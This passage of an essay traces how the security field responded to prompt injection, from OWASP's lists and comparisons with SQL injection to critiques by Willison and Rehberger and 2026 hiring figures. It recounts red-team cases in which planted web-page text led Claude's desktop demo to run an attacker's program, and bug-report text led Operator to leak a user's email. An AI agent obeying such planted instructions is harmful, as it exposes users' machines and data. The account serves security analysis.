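Prompt injection reached OWASP's list 11 months after it was named. The comparable gap for SQL injection was longer. Jeff Forristal, a hacker who wrote as rain.forest.puppy, described the attack in the magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. Wilson dates Williams's first Top 10 of web risks to 2001, which would be two to three years later. The first published edition is usually dated 2003, which makes the gap more than four years.

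The people of 2023 had advantages that their predecessors lacked, though. OWASP only started in 2001, so anyone who wanted to publish such a list in 1998 would have had no organisation, no format and few readers. Wilson points out that the web was still young when Williams wrote his list, and that most developers had little idea how to build a secure site. Wilson had a format to copy, a volunteer organisation to join, Williams as a colleague and a draft written by ChatGPT.

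Publishing a list of risks early doesn't guarantee that applications will soon be safe. David C put the peak around 2010, several years after OWASP's web list appeared. OWASP published its list for language models sooner, but had no comparable fix to recommend.

Wilson told ReversingLabs in 2026 that when the first list came out, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could mostly avoid if they were careful enough. He said this had proved false, and that people in the field now consider prompt injection as unavoidable as death and taxes. He may be remembering the mood accurately, but the 2023 text had already ruled out foolproof prevention inside the model, so at least some of his contributors already knew the comparison was wrong.

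### The charge of tardiness

Tal Skverer, head of research at the security company Astrix, called the agent list a "remarkably quick turnaround" in a comment that OWASP published with it. Two years earlier, in RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Willison had said that 14 months had passed since he named the attack and he had yet to see a convincing solution, which he found "terrifying".

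In those 14 months security people had given talks, published a list and opened paid bounties. Willison was looking for a fix, whereas the table tracks how long the field took to organise, which can happen quite fast even if nobody finds a fix.

It is hard to blame companies for not fixing prompt injection when nobody knew how. Willison said in the same interview that OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the problem, and that anyone who solved it would have made a major discovery. His complaint about the image link in ChatGPT was stronger, because companies knew how to block that route. Google had already restricted which images its Bard chatbot could load. A researcher got around the restriction using a Google service that lets people host small programs on Google's network, and Google closed that gap after he reported it. OpenAI had known about the flaw in ChatGPT since April and had only just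 begun to act by the end of the year.

His other example was Meta, which had released a set of safety tools called Purple Llama a few days before. None of the tools dealt with prompt injection. The accompanying 27-page document mentioned it once, and defined it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is closer to a jailbreak. OWASP's list had been out for four months by then and security teams were already using it, but a large AI company could still overlook it.

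In his 2025 essay on the normalisation of deviance, Rehberger argues that companies become less careful the longer they go without an accident, which is a more serious criticism than slowness. Willison discussed the essay on 10 December 2025, the date on OWASP's press release for the agent list, and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing loss. He had made almost the same prediction to RedMonk in 2023.

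Rehberger's tests show that companies released agents with a weakness they knew about. When he tried Anthropic's desktop demonstration in October 2024, he put instructions on a web page to download and run a program. Claude followed them, working out that it first had to make the file executable. The program then connected the computer to a server that an attacker could use to control it. Anthropic had specifically warned about this danger in the instructions for the demonstration.

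In February 2025 Rehberger tested Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, which normally asked the user before submitting a form. He used a page that sent text as soon as anyone typed it, with no submit button. Text planted in a bug report led Operator to copy the user's private email address from a site where the user was logged in and type it into that page.

These cases are good evidence that companies accepted a known risk, but weaker evidence of the gradual forgetting that Rehberger describes. Anthropic published a warning, and OpenAI had built a check that failed in a case it hadn't foreseen. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaced most human approvals in 2026, looks more like his pattern. But Anthropic measured how badly people performed as checkers before removing them from the default setting, whereas Rehberger describes companies dropping precautions because nothing has gone wrong. Testing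 his idea properly would require comparing a company's internal rules for releasing agents over several years.

When Scott Clinton, a co-founder of OWASP's AI project, introduced new guides in March 2026, he said the security community was "still racing to catch up".

### What the hiring figures count

Companies were looking for more security staff by then. Cybersecurity job postings rose 11 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Glassdoor figures published in The Indian Express. Recruiters of senior staff described a much sharper rise. Austin Cowan of the search firm Heidrick & Struggles said the sort of job he used to see once a year now came up every week. Michael Piacente of Hitch Partners, another search firm, estimated that requests for highly technical security executives had risen five- to sevenfold since the previous autumn, and said his firm was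 turning clients away.

Very little of this can be attributed to prompt injection. Employers wanted people to deal with flaws in code that AI helped write, and to prepare for attackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software. An engineer hired for either job might never test a language model. Cowan's clients asked for executives who had handled break-ins and protected data and who could review code, all long-established security skills.

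Recruiters often cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, as a reason for hiring. But Anthropic announced it in April, after the quarter Glassdoor measured, so it can't explain the 11 per cent.

The Glassdoor figure doesn't separate AI security jobs from other security jobs, so the number of AI security jobs can't be calculated from it. Suppose employers posted 100 security jobs in the first quarter of 2025, five of them in AI security, and 111 a year later. The AI jobs might have tripled to 15 while the others rose from 95 to 96, or the AI jobs might have stayed at five while the others rose to 106. The total would grow by 11 per cent either way. Counting AI security jobs properly would mean searching the text of the advertisements for duties such as testing agents, and then checking that the employer hired someone.

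OpenAI's advertisements for agent-security engineers are better evidence of demand for these particular skills than pay is, although there were only a few of them. Cowan said packages of $7 million or $8 million were becoming more common for security executives, but executives at that level run whole departments, and their pay reflects general demand for security executives.

The security engineer Brian Gaudenti's career shows how the two kinds of demand can mix. He left a job investigating threats at a large technology company in November 2025 and struggled to find another, despite more than ten years of experience. At a conference in March, he noticed other engineers using AI to write code. He used it to make some music, websites and apps, added them to his portfolio, and soon found a job building the security team at an AI start-up. He had shown employers that he could use AI, which is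 different from knowing how to attack or defend it, and the start-up may have needed ordinary security at least as much as AI security.

Lea Kissner, LinkedIn's head of security, was also hiring and wanted engineers who understood complicated company systems and could cope with uncertainty. Kissner didn't expect the profession to understand how to do AI security sustainably "for at least several years."
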